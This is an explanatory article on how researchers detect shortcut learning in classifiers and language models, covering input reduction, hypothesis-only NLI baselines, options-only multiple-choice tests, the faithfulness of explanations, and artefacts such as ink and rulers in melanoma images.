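Let f(y | x) be the network's confidence in its original answer y when it reads the input x, and let x₋ᵢ be the same input without word i. The importance of that word is

importance(i) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

The score is positive if the network becomes less confident without the word. To save time, Feng and colleagues estimated the scores from gradients and report that this picked the same words for removal. The procedure deletes the lowest-scoring word, recalculates the scores for the shorter text, and repeats these steps until a deletion would change the answer. To find the shortest fragments, the researchers also let the procedure delete any of the five lowest-scoring words. Unlike the search for sufficient input subsets, input reduction sets no minimum confidence.

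One SQuAD question is "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" In the accompanying paragraph, John Jacob Astor IV gives Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, but Tesla spends it on experiments in Colorado Springs. The network answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was reduced to the word "did", it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

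The network still had the paragraph, so it may have a default answer for that paragraph that almost any short question would produce. Running the network with an empty question or a different single word would test this.

The fragments were typically one or two words long. Feng and colleagues showed crowd workers either the full or the shortened version of 200 examples per task, all of which the network had answered correctly. The shortening method keeps the network's answer the same.

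| Task | Average words left | People's score, full version | People's score, fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.3 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, entailment | 1.5 (all labels) | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| SNLI, neutral | 1.5 (all labels) | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 1.5 (all labels) | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| VQA | 2.3 | 76.1% | 40.6% |

The SQuAD scores are F1 scores, which give credit for marking part of the right answer. Overall, the network's confidence was slightly lower on the fragments than on the full versions for SQuAD and SNLI, and higher for VQA.

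People's scores fell sharply on SQuAD, VQA and the entailment examples, but hardly at all on the neutral ones. Someone who can't connect a stray word with the premise may well choose "neutral", and so be correct without having understood the example. When workers chose between these fragments and randomly shortened ones of the same length, they showed little preference on most of the tasks.

A fragment can also support a different answer from the full input. In one SNLI example, the premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street". The network correctly answered "contradiction". It gave the same answer, with a confidence of 0.71, when the hypothesis was reduced to "dancing", which the premise supports.

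Feng and colleagues attribute these results mainly to overconfidence, since ordinary training doesn't teach a network to be unsure about incomplete questions. Another SQuAD paragraph describes where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised before the Super Bowl. The procedure first removed "Broncos" from the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The question no longer had a single answer, but the network's confidence stayed at about 0.9. This doesn't establish that the network ignored the name in the full question. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would test that, because the right answer would change.

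The importance scores were also unstable. In a question about a contest, removing a single other word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. A heatmap of the full question may therefore be a poor guide to what the network would do with part of it.

The researchers then trained the networks further to be uncertain about the fragments. Accuracy on full inputs barely changed, while the average SQuAD fragment grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and people's score on these fragments rose from 31.7 to 51.6. For example, one question's fragment changed from "Did" to "spend Astor money on ?". Further training on randomly shortened inputs didn't have this effect. The longer fragments make more sense to people, but the networks may only have become less confident about short questions, without any change in how they used complete ones.

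When Feng and colleagues gave 150 of the SNLI fragments to a network of a different design, it assigned the same label as the original network 81.3% of the time. The CIFAR-10 pixel fragments transferred far less well. One likely reason for the difference is that certain words in SNLI hypotheses predict the label, so different networks learn the same associations.

### Labels predicted from the hypothesis alone

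A partial-input test checks for such associations. The researcher removes the same part of every example, trains a new model on what is left, and tests it on examples shortened the same way. In a hypothesis-only test, the researcher removes the premise. The hypothesis "A man is asleep" could be true, false or uncertain depending on the premise, so the model should do little better than always predicting the most common label.

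In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that uses only the words and word pairs in the hypothesis. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test examples correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a similar collection with more varied texts, the classifier scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a hypothesis-only neural network on ten datasets. It did better than always choosing the most common label on six of them, and reached 69.0% on SNLI.

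The way people produced SNLI explains much of this. Crowd workers saw a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Gururangan and colleagues found that the workers had developed habits for each:

- For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "animal" for "dog", or removed words from the premise.
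- For neutral hypotheses, they added a purpose or a cause. These sentences had a median length of nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer.
- For contradictions, they used words such as "nobody" and "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity.

The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits. Their example premise was "Two dogs are running through a field", and the example hypotheses included "There are animals outdoors" and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". In Poliak and colleagues' counts, every SNLI hypothesis containing "Nobody" was a contradiction, as were 88% of those containing "sleeping".

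In other datasets, the network could do without the premise for different reasons. Software created one of Poliak and colleagues' datasets by replacing words in existing sentences, which often made the hypotheses that weren't entailed ungrammatical. Of 50 hypotheses that the network correctly labelled "entailed", 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that it correctly labelled "not entailed". In a third dataset, the network could classify "Experts were sentient" as true and "The campaign was sentient" as false without the premise, because experts are sentient and campaigns aren't. Poliak and colleagues distinguish this kind of background knowledge from accidental patterns in the data, although both raise a hypothesis-only score.

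*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on inference examples written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on sentences from other models than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' sentences share patterns that differ from those in the crowd workers' sentences.

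### A sufficient fragment may not be what the full model uses

In an invented example, the premise is "A family is eating at a picnic table" and the hypothesis is "Nobody is eating". A hypothesis-only model can answer "contradiction" because of the word "nobody". A model that receives both sentences might also rely on that word, or it might compare the sentences. Both methods give the right answer, so the score doesn't show which one the model used.

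If the premise is changed to "The park is completely deserted", the same hypothesis now follows from it. A model that relies on the word "nobody" will still predict "contradiction", while one that compares the two sentences will predict "entailment".

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) ran this kind of test in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They selected SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote 300 premises so that the label changed. For example, one hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking the ox through a green field, and in the new one, it is carrying her across the Sahara.

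After training on ordinary SNLI examples with both premise and hypothesis, the pretrained language model RoBERTa labelled about 73% of the edited pairs correctly, compared with 91% of the ordinary test pairs. A model that used only the hypothesis would have kept its old answers and mislabelled nearly all the edited pairs. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that full-input models do use the premise, even when the hypothesis alone would have been enough to predict the label.

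Accuracy was 90% when an edit turned a contradiction into an entailment but only 42% when it turned a neutral pair into one, although the paper describes accuracy as consistently above 70%. Each group had 50 pairs, so the shortfall is too large to dismiss as chance. The network may have kept answering "neutral" because of cues such as purpose clauses, or these edits may have required harder inferences.

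Gururangan and colleagues had reached a less favourable conclusion about full-input models. They divided the test examples by whether their hypothesis-only classifier got them right. The best of three full-input networks scored 93.4% on the examples the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. They took this gap as evidence of heavy reliance on the hypothesis, and it is consistent with that reading. But a network that always gave the classifier's answer would have scored zero on the second group, so the 72.7% also suggests that the network made considerable use of the premise.

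Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the test in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* by replacing each premise with one from a randomly chosen example. Two unrelated sentences should normally be labelled "neutral", so they took the pairs that a model had originally given another label and counted how often its answer changed after the replacement.

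Models changed at least 97% of these answers on RTE, a small inference dataset, but only 47% to 82% on MultiNLI. On a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, models trained on the questions alone scored as high as 98.5%, but models trained on complete examples changed about 98% of their answers when given a different paragraph. A strong partial-input score therefore did not reliably predict how the full model behaved.

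These results weaken the general claim in Srikanth and Rudinger's title, but the two tests differ because an edited premise still concerns the same scene, while a random one may be unrelated to the hypothesis. A model may use the premise when it is relevant and rely on the hypothesis when it isn't. Elazar and colleagues also had to leave out SNLI, because its captions are so similar that "neutral" was the right label for only 70% of the random pairs they checked.

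Adding random pairs labelled "neutral" to the training data raised one MultiNLI model's rate of changed answers from 71.5% to 99.7%. Its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%, so that measure didn't reveal the difference. However, Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the model could have passed the test simply by learning that sentences with no words in common are neutral.

Researchers still edit inputs for this reason. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) studies language models that judge where an AI agent's work went wrong. The paper moves a cue within the record of the work but leaves the error in place, so any change in the judge's answer must come from moving the cue.

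### Patterns that a partial-input test misses

If a hypothesis-only model does no better than chance, the dataset may still contain an easy pattern that involves both sentences. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built one by adding a code word to each sentence. The code word in the premise is A, C or E, and the one in the hypothesis is B, D or F. Together they determine the label:

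| Code word in premise | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. If the combinations are equally common, one code word alone leaves all three labels equally likely, so neither a hypothesis-only nor a premise-only model can use the code. A model given both sentences can memorize the nine combinations and get a perfect score without using anything else in the text.

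Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber then looked for a similar pattern in the real SNLI data. Their hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the premise to its input raised the score to 74.6%. The gain of 4.5 points equals 15% of the 29.9% of examples that the first model got wrong, and the researchers describe these as "hard" examples that a model can solve with one extra word.

In one case, the extra word "camera" changed the model's answer for the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" from "entailment" to the correct "contradiction". The researchers regard the word as useless to a person and so as an accidental pattern. That is debatable, because people often smile for a camera, and someone who had to guess might use the same clue. But the clue is unreliable, and the full premise states that the boy is smiling.

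### Multiple-choice tests without the question

The corresponding check for a multiple-choice test is to give the model only the answer options. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tried this with four large language models and three tests, putting a few worked examples in the prompt instead of training the models. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model did significantly better than always picking the most common answer letter.

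In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on the options from part of each test and then tested it on the rest. Raw scores are hard to compare because the tests have different numbers of options. If a model can identify the answer to a share p of the questions and picks at random among k options on the others, its accuracy is p + (1 − p)/k. The last column gives p, calculated from this formula.

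| Test | Chance | Accuracy with options only | Share known, allowing for guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about pictures) | 10% | 51% | 46% |

The correction is rough, because a model may rule out some options without knowing the answer, but it does show that MMLU-Pro's options reveal more about the answer than MMLU's do. A language model wrote the wrong options that MMLU-Pro added, and Chandak and colleagues suggest that this practice makes the problem worse. Wrong options from one source can differ in style from right answers from another, and a trained classifier can learn the difference.

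On MMMU-Pro, the model saw only the answer options, without the picture or the question. Its 51% score measures how much the options reveal by themselves. It doesn't measure how many more answers a model could get if it also had the question but not the picture, or whether vision-language models ignore pictures when they have them.

Elazar and colleagues' test is relevant to that last point, though it used two older models. One of them, BLIP, changed 65.1% of the answers they examined when they swapped the pictures in VQA, and 89.6% when they swapped the questions. The higher rate for questions suggests that BLIP was more sensitive to text than to pictures, although they describe the result as greater attention to pictures. Some answers should stay the same after a swap. In 4 of the 25 picture swaps they checked by hand, the original answer was still right, mostly because the answer to a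 yes-or-no question was still "no".

More capable language models also do well on multiple-choice questions when given only the answer options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on ARC (school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Letting the models write out their reasoning first improved options-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test, compared with at least 25 when they also had the question.

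### Dataset faults and reasonable guesses

A model may score well when given only the answer options because it saw the test during training, because the options contain accidental cues, or because it inferred the probable question from the options.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger tested for memorization by leaving the options blank or replacing all four with the right answer, so that a model could identify the correct letter only by remembering it. Models given these prompts did better than always choosing the most common letter in only one case, and only barely, so memory of the exact test items probably doesn't explain the earlier models' success.

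The researchers also asked the models to guess the missing question and then answer it. They examined 43 ARC cases in which LLaMA-2 guessed an answerable question and then chose the right option. In 42% of them, the guessed question meant the same as the original.

The 2025 study examined the reasoning three newer models wrote before answering. One researcher sorted 180 examples from ARC by strategy, and a second independently labelled 20 of them, with 93% agreement. Some models relied on superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled facts, rejected false statements, noticed what the options had in common or guessed the question. Guessed questions matched the original 83% of the time when the model answered correctly, compared with 9% when it answered incorrectly.

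Superficial cues were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger therefore argue that answering correctly from the options alone is not always a fault. They treat this as "soft evidence" because a model's written reasoning may leave out what produced its answer. They also can't rule out that the models had seen the questions in training.

Whether a strategy counts as a fault depends partly on what the test should measure. A science test is meant to assess the knowledge needed to reject "spiders eat grass", but not the ability to spot the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. Gemini 2.5 Pro used this second strategy to pick "car engine" when it saw the options "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle" without the question. The question asked which would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, so "car engine"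 was right. When the researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", the model chose "glass bottle", which was wrong.

That repair removes a flaw from the item but doesn't show that Gemini used the flaw when it had the question. It may have used the fact that burning fuel gives off heat instead. Even a sensible guess can be a problem for the test, because if a model can reconstruct the question from the options, its score partly measures how well it guesses what examiners ask.

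An analyst could keep the same options and write a new question that makes a different one correct, such as "Which of these keeps food cold?" A model that uses the question should switch to "refrigerator", while one that picks the odd one out should stay with "car engine". Chandak and colleagues propose removing the options, so that the model writes its own answer and a second model compares it with the correct one. This prevents options-only guessing, but it works only for questions that are specific enough without the options.

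### Stated reasons and the features behind an answer

Language models can also explain their answers in words, which gives another way to compare their evidence with a person's. In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026) compare these explanations with criteria that specialists use. They worked with ten specialists in medicine, cosmology and psychology on seven tasks, one of which is predicting whether a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within 12 hours. For each task, a language model drafted a list of criteria from published research, and the specialists corrected it. One criterion for sepsis is that the patient is over 65.

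A second language model, GPT-5-mini, splits each explanation into claims and discards unsupported or irrelevant ones. It groups the remaining claims by criterion and rates each group as a complete match (1), a partial match (0.5) or no match (0). Each remaining claim gets the highest rating of any group it belongs to, and discarded claims get 0. The score is the average over all claims.

Suppose an explanation of a sepsis prediction contains four claims: the patient is 72, has some fever, seems calm and arrived on a Tuesday. If the evaluator rates these claims 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, the T-FIX score is the average, 0.375. An explanation that mentioned only the patient's age would score 1, because the T-FIX score, like saliency coverage, does not penalize leaving out other important evidence.

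To check the ratings, Havaldar and colleagues had six trained annotators review 35 explanations and asked the specialists to assess 10 to 20 claims per dataset. The specialists largely agreed with the automatic ratings, but the medical prompts needed more revision because some criteria combine several symptoms.

Havaldar and colleagues distinguish agreement with experts from faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured faithfulness by scoring how much each input feature contributed both to a model's answer and to the explanation the model gave afterwards. The two sets of scores often differed.

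Admoni and colleagues then trained models on pairs of explanations to prefer the one whose feature scores better matched those of the answer. This made the scores for explanations and answers match more closely without reducing accuracy on the task. Ordinary training on the same data improved the match less. How informative a closer match is depends on how well the saliency method measures feature importance.

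A model's explanation could mention a patient's age and get a perfect T-FIX score even if the prediction was based on something else in the record, such as the name of the ward. An analyst could test this by changing only the age, say from 72 to 40, and checking whether the predicted risk falls.

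## Melanoma images: marks and skin outside the lesion

Melanoma is the deadliest form of skin cancer, and patients are much more likely to survive if a doctor finds it early. Dermatologists examine suspicious moles through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens with its own light, and often photograph what they see. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) gathers such photographs from clinics in many countries, and researchers use them to train classifiers.

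Boggust and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images from ISIC's 2016 challenge to label lesions as malignant or benign. Its balanced accuracy on the validation images was 0.822. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of malignant and benign lesions that a model labels correctly, so a model can't score well by calling everything benign. However, it doesn't show which kind of error is more common. A model that correctly labels 95% of melanomas and 69.4% of benign lesions scores 0.822, but so does a model with those rates swapped, which would miss nearly a third of the melanomas.

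G was the area inside the outline of the lesion, and S was again the five highest-ranked LIME patches for the network's own answer.

### Half an hour with a dermatologist

Boggust and colleagues reviewed these images with one dermatologist for 30 minutes. They showed examples of each pattern and asked open-ended questions, and the dermatologist chose what to look at next.

The dermatologist agreed with the network on malignant lesions in the human-aligned group, where S and the outline nearly coincided, and said "obviously it does a pretty good job." The sufficient subsets caused some concern because their patches covered only part of the lesion and sometimes left out areas with clear signs of cancer. The five-patch limit may explain some of these omissions, as with the tractor's tyre.

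In the context-dependent images, S covered the lesion and some surrounding skin. Boggust and colleagues had thought this might make the dermatologist distrust the network, but the dermatologist found these images especially interesting. Cancerous cells can lie beyond the visible edge of a melanoma, so the network might be detecting "really subtle changes that we are not picking up".

The dermatologist's opinion changed with the sufficient-context and distractor images, where S lay on distant skin or on artefacts (objects and marks unrelated to the disease). Some of these artefacts appeared only in the benign images, so the network could use them to answer "benign". The dermatologist could tolerate a few such cases, but said "I would discard the model" after seeing how many there were.

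Boggust and colleagues argue that someone looking at randomly chosen images might have missed this problem. That is plausible, but seeing many similar faults together can also make them seem more common than they are. In describing the session, they don't report how many images showed each pattern, so readers can't judge whether the dermatologist's impression was accurate.

Rejecting the whole model is a cautious choice for someone responsible for patients. A developer would also want to know how well the network does when there is no artefact to use. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) tests this with the coloured patches that appear beside some benign ISIC lesions. It reports accuracy separately for images with and without the patches, and treats the extra accuracy on images with patches as an error. The researchers removed each patch by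 covering it with clean skin from elsewhere.

### Skin and stickers can produce the same scores

Suppose a lesion's outline covers 40 pixels and S covers 80, including the whole lesion. SC is then 0.5 and GTC is 1. The other 40 pixels in S could be skin that contains cancerous cells or a coloured sticker. The scores would be the same either way, so the dermatologist could tell which it was only by looking at the pictures and applying medical knowledge.

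An analyst could draw a second outline around every artefact and measure how much of S falls inside it. That would separate stickers from skin, but it wouldn't show whether the highlighted skin contained any sign of disease. Some of that skin may be in S only because LIME works with whole patches. If a lesion is smaller than five patches, S has to extend beyond it.

The saliency method may also favour artefacts. In HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images, a bright measuring ruler often appears in the upper right corner. *CAMEO* (2026) reports that GradCAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, consistently highlights this ruler because the method responds strongly to sharp, high-contrast edges. If that explanation is right, a highlighted ruler is weak evidence that the network used the ruler for the diagnosis.

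*CAMEO* uses the saliency maps to make additional training images, so it first excludes the ruler area and the outer 20% of each picture. The exclusion keeps the ruler out of the new images, but it also makes the maps look more medically sensible without changing the network that produced them. An analyst who saw only the cleaned maps could wrongly conclude that the network ignored the ruler.

### How ink and rulers become linked to a diagnosis

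Artefacts can predict a diagnosis because doctors don't photograph all lesions in the same way. Dermatologists often mark a lesion with blue or purple ink before a biopsy, and they choose lesions with visible signs that make them suspect cancer. Ink is therefore likely to appear more often beside melanomas than beside harmless moles.

Ink marks may even correlate with the type of melanoma. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network for distinguishing melanomas that had grown deeper from those still in the top layer of skin. The researchers acknowledge a theoretical risk that doctors were more likely to outline the thicker, more suspicious lesions.

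Rulers can become linked to melanoma in a similar way. Doctors use them to record a lesion's size, and they have more reason to measure a lesion that looks dangerous because melanomas tend to be larger than benign lesions. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) lists ruler marks among the defects in ISIC images.

Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2026) explain in *OASIS* that the dermatoscope's round lens also leaves dark corners in the image, and that their shape depends on the camera's magnification. If a cancer hospital used one kind of lens and a general clinic another, a classifier could use the corners to infer where a picture came from, and therefore which diagnosis was more likely. Markers in the corners of chest radiographs can identify a hospital in the same way.

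An artefact can also be associated with the benign diagnosis, as the coloured patches in ISIC are. If one clinic used coloured stickers and contributed only images of benign moles, a network could learn to treat a sticker as evidence that a lesion is benign. If another clinic later put a sticker beside a melanoma, the network might call the melanoma benign, which is more dangerous than calling a benign mole malignant.

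These links can persist in new patients from the same clinics, because the doctors there have the same habits. A network that relies heavily on artefacts can therefore score well when tested on those patients, and researchers have to change the images to measure that reliance.

### Classifying pictures with the lesion removed

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, asked how well a network could classify lesions it couldn't see. They used 2,594 ISIC images and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a collection made for teaching doctors. They trained and tested separate Inception-v4 networks on four versions of the images:

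| Version | What the researchers covered | What remained visible |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Nothing | The whole image |
| Only Skin | The inside of the lesion | The lesion's silhouette and the surrounding skin |
| Bbox | A rectangle around the lesion | The rectangle's size and the skin outside it |
| Bbox70 | A square of at least 250 × 250 pixels in a 299 × 299 image | About 30% of the image, mostly near its edges |

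Bissoto and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 50%. The AUC fell as they covered more of the image, but even on the Bbox70 version of the Atlas it stayed above 67%, the figure for 157 German dermatologists who had judged complete images in an earlier study. Replacing every image with a blank one lowered the AUC to 50%.

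The comparison with dermatologists is limited because they judged a different set of 100 images, chosen at random from ISIC, while the Atlas contains many clear teaching examples. A standard checklist that adds up points for seven visual signs reached an AUC of 91.7% on the Atlas. The network's result shows that the covered images still contained information about the diagnosis, but not that the network would outperform a dermatologist on the same images.

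Some of that information may have come from the black boxes covering the lesions, as it can with pixel fragments. If a lesion needed a box larger than 250 × 250 pixels, Bissoto and colleagues kept the larger box, so its size still showed that the lesion was very large. They also centred each box on the lesion, which revealed the lesion's position. The check with blank images can't rule out either cue, because those images contain no boxes. Training a network on the black boxes alone, with everything else white, would show how much information the boxes provide.

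Bissoto and colleagues also trained networks on ISIC and tested them on the Atlas. The networks performed worse but could still classify images without the lesions. The researchers suggest that the two collections may share a bias. They left it to later work to identify the artefacts responsible, although *CAMEO* cites their study as implicating rulers, ink, hair and frame borders.

They then tried the reverse, giving networks the evidence that dermatologists look for. ISIC includes maps of five such features, including streaks and the net-like pattern of pigment in some moles. Networks given only these maps did worse than networks given only the skin outside the lesion. Adding the maps to complete images didn't help. The maps are less detailed than the Atlas's records and may leave out what a doctor needs, such as whether a pigment pattern is typical. Even so, the rest of the image was more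 useful to networks trained on ISIC than the annotated features were.

These results show what information the datasets contain. Like a hypothesis-only model of sentence pairs, a network that has never seen a lesion can't show what a network trained on complete images relies on. Finding that out requires changing the input to an already trained network.

### Photographing the same moles with and without ink

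Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a network that was approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images. They photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, marked the skin with gentian violet, a purple surgical ink, and photographed the same lesions again. They also cropped the marked pictures to remove the ink.

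| Images | Melanomas detected | Benign moles cleared | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 of 23 (95.7%) | 90 of 107 (84.1%) | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 of 23 (100%) | 49 of 107 (45.8%) | 58 | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 23 of 23 (100%) | 104 of 107 (97.2%) | 3 | 0.993 |

The counts were calculated from the published percentages. Ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. Both sets of photographs showed the same moles, so differences between patients can't explain the increase. Saliency maps made with the plain gradient method also highlighted the ink, but the comparison of photographs is much stronger evidence.

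Detecting one more melanoma is too small a difference to show that ink improves detection. The AUC fell much less than the share of benign moles the network cleared, because ink raised scores generally but left melanomas mostly ranked above moles. A clinic that marked every lesion could compensate by raising the score at which the network reports a melanoma, but a single cut-off couldn't compensate if the clinic marked only some lesions.

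Ink could even improve the measured AUC in ordinary use if doctors mark mainly the lesions that turn out to be melanomas, because the marks raise those lesions' scores. The network's scores would then partly reflect the doctor's own suspicion, and a doctor who treated them as an independent second opinion would be overconfident.

Winkler and colleagues suggest that the network learned the association because ink was common in its melanoma training images, but they didn't test this in the study. The cropped images are an imperfect control, because cropping removed skin as well as ink and may have made the lesion larger in the picture. That could explain why the network did better on them than on the original unmarked photographs.

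### Tests of newer models

Image generators let researchers add artefacts without photographing patients again. In *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, Jin and Ghassemi (2025) used one to insert a single type of artefact at a time, and also covered or filtered parts of the images. They found that melanoma classifiers were sensitive to ink markings, rulers and patches. A generator may slightly alter the lesion while adding a ruler, so a useful control would be to redraw the same area without the ruler.

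Sizikova and colleagues avoid that problem by simulating the skin, lesion and artefacts in three dimensions and rendering pictures with and without the artefact. They used the pictures to train models to outline lesions, not to diagnose them. Their software adds rulers, colour-calibration charts and dark frames only when the lesion is small, to avoid covering it. Comparing matched pairs would still be fair, but a diagnostic network trained on a mixture of these pictures could learn a new shortcut, that lesions beside rulers are small.

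Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, tested models that answer written questions about pictures. Their method, which needs no outline of the lesion, has three steps:

1. A separate model scores how strongly each photograph matches each of about 20,000 common words and a list of dermatology terms.
2. For each word, a linear model finds the direction in the tested model's internal values that best predicts those scores.
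3. The researchers calculate how much the tested model's score for "malignant" would change if its internal values moved slightly in that direction.

A test of the method on artificial pictures of shapes used a feature that counted against a label in training but appeared with it in the test pictures. The method correctly identified the feature's effect on the model in 92% of 60 cases, while a comparison method that used only correlations in the test pictures was correct in 18%. But the method failed on features defined by their position, such as left and right, which saliency maps handle well.

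For skin lesions, the words that raised the "malignant" score included "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin). Janizek and colleagues looked at the photographs that matched these words most strongly and found blue and purple ink marks. To test whether the model used the ink, they added purple dots to artificial pictures of skin. On dark skin, the dots raised the "malignant" probability whether or not the prompt included worked examples, but on light skin they did so only when the prompt included no examples.

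The researchers suggest that ink may have been distributed differently across skin types in the example photographs. Repeating the test with ink-free examples would check this. This matters to anyone auditing such a model, because it may pass with one prompt and fail with another.

Janizek and colleagues ran this test on OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model not designed for diagnosis. They needed access to a model's internal values, which commercial systems don't provide. They chose this one because, like GPT-4o in an earlier study, it did better on dark skin and worse on light skin when given examples. Their results don't measure how strongly GPT-4o or any newer commercial model responds to ink.

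### When the surrounding skin is evidence

Skin around the lesion is harder to judge than ink or stickers, which are not signs of disease. Bissoto and colleagues consider it unlikely that useful medical information remained at the edges of their images, because the scoring rules doctors use for melanoma depend on the lesion itself. But they also mention that dermatologists consider the lesion's location on the body and the patient's age, and the surrounding skin can offer clues to both. The researchers who classified invasive melanomas regretted that their photographs showed so little surrounding skin, which made it hard to assess sun damage and other pigmented spots. Some of the accuracy that remained after the lesion was removed may therefore have come from legitimate evidence.

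It can be hard to tell whether a classifier's use of body site is a fault. Janizek and colleagues found that another version of OpenFlamingo gave lower probabilities of malignancy for pictures of the face, neck and scalp than for plain skin, which they warn could lead to missed cancers. The lower estimates would be reasonable if lesions on those sites were less often malignant among the patients the model serves, but not if they came only from which facial lesions people happened to photograph. Finding out which explanation is right requires data on patients. A saliency map would help little because the clues to body site are spread across the whole picture.

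The network that Winkler and colleagues tested did best on images cropped to show less of the surrounding skin, which is some evidence that this skin isn't always necessary. The result comes from one network and 130 lesions, and the change in magnification may have improved performance.

To test the dermatologist's idea about subtle changes, a researcher could keep each lesion and replace the skin around it with skin from another patient, matched for colour and body site. If the network's score didn't change, the highlighted skin was probably unimportant. If it did, the researcher could compare the changes with pathologists' reports on how far cancerous cells extended beyond the visible edge. If the network had learned to detect those cells, its score should fall most for lesions where they had spread into the replaced skin. Repeating the comparison on images from a hospital with different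 equipment would help rule out the camera as the explanation. Researchers have tried to train networks to ignore markings, rulers and differences between instruments, as in *Skin Deep Unlearning* (Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2021). Whether to train them to ignore surrounding skin too depends on whether it contains signs of disease.

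## Coloured squares and hair colour: measuring shortcut use over a whole dataset

The dermatologist turned against the melanoma classifier after half an hour with selected images. A session like that can raise a suspicion, but a developer who has to choose between two models needs a figure for each of them over the whole test set. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Explanation Alignment*, get one by averaging. They score how well the salient set S matches the annotated set G in every image, and report the mean next to the model's accuracy. If Aᵢ is the score for image i and there are N images, then

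explanation alignment = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_N) / N

They use two scores for A, the IoU of S and G and the pointing game. The pointing game is 1 if the most salient pixel lies inside G and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of images in which that pixel falls on the marked evidence. It needs no cut-off. It is equivalent to saliency coverage (SC) with a salient set of one pixel, so it can't measure how much of the evidence a model used.

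Averages also hide differences between images. A model with an IoU of 0.3 on every image has the same mean as one with 0.6 on half of them and 0 on the rest, but only the second seems to ignore the evidence half the time. The formula averages right and wrong predictions together, so a "confuser" raises the mean just as a human-aligned prediction does. Plotting the scores separately for right and wrong predictions would show both differences.

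The pointing game comes from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), which used it to compare saliency methods on the same network. Bang and colleagues use it to compare networks, keeping the saliency method fixed. In both cases, either the network or the saliency method can cause a miss.

The 2016 paper also scored a baseline that always points at the centre of the picture. On two collections of photographs, it hit the right object 69.5% of the time (PASCAL VOC07) and 27.7% of the time (COCO, where objects are often small). The best saliency method reached 85.1% and 53.8%. A score of 70% can therefore be very good or little better than the baseline, depending on the size and position of the objects.

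### A coloured square in the corner

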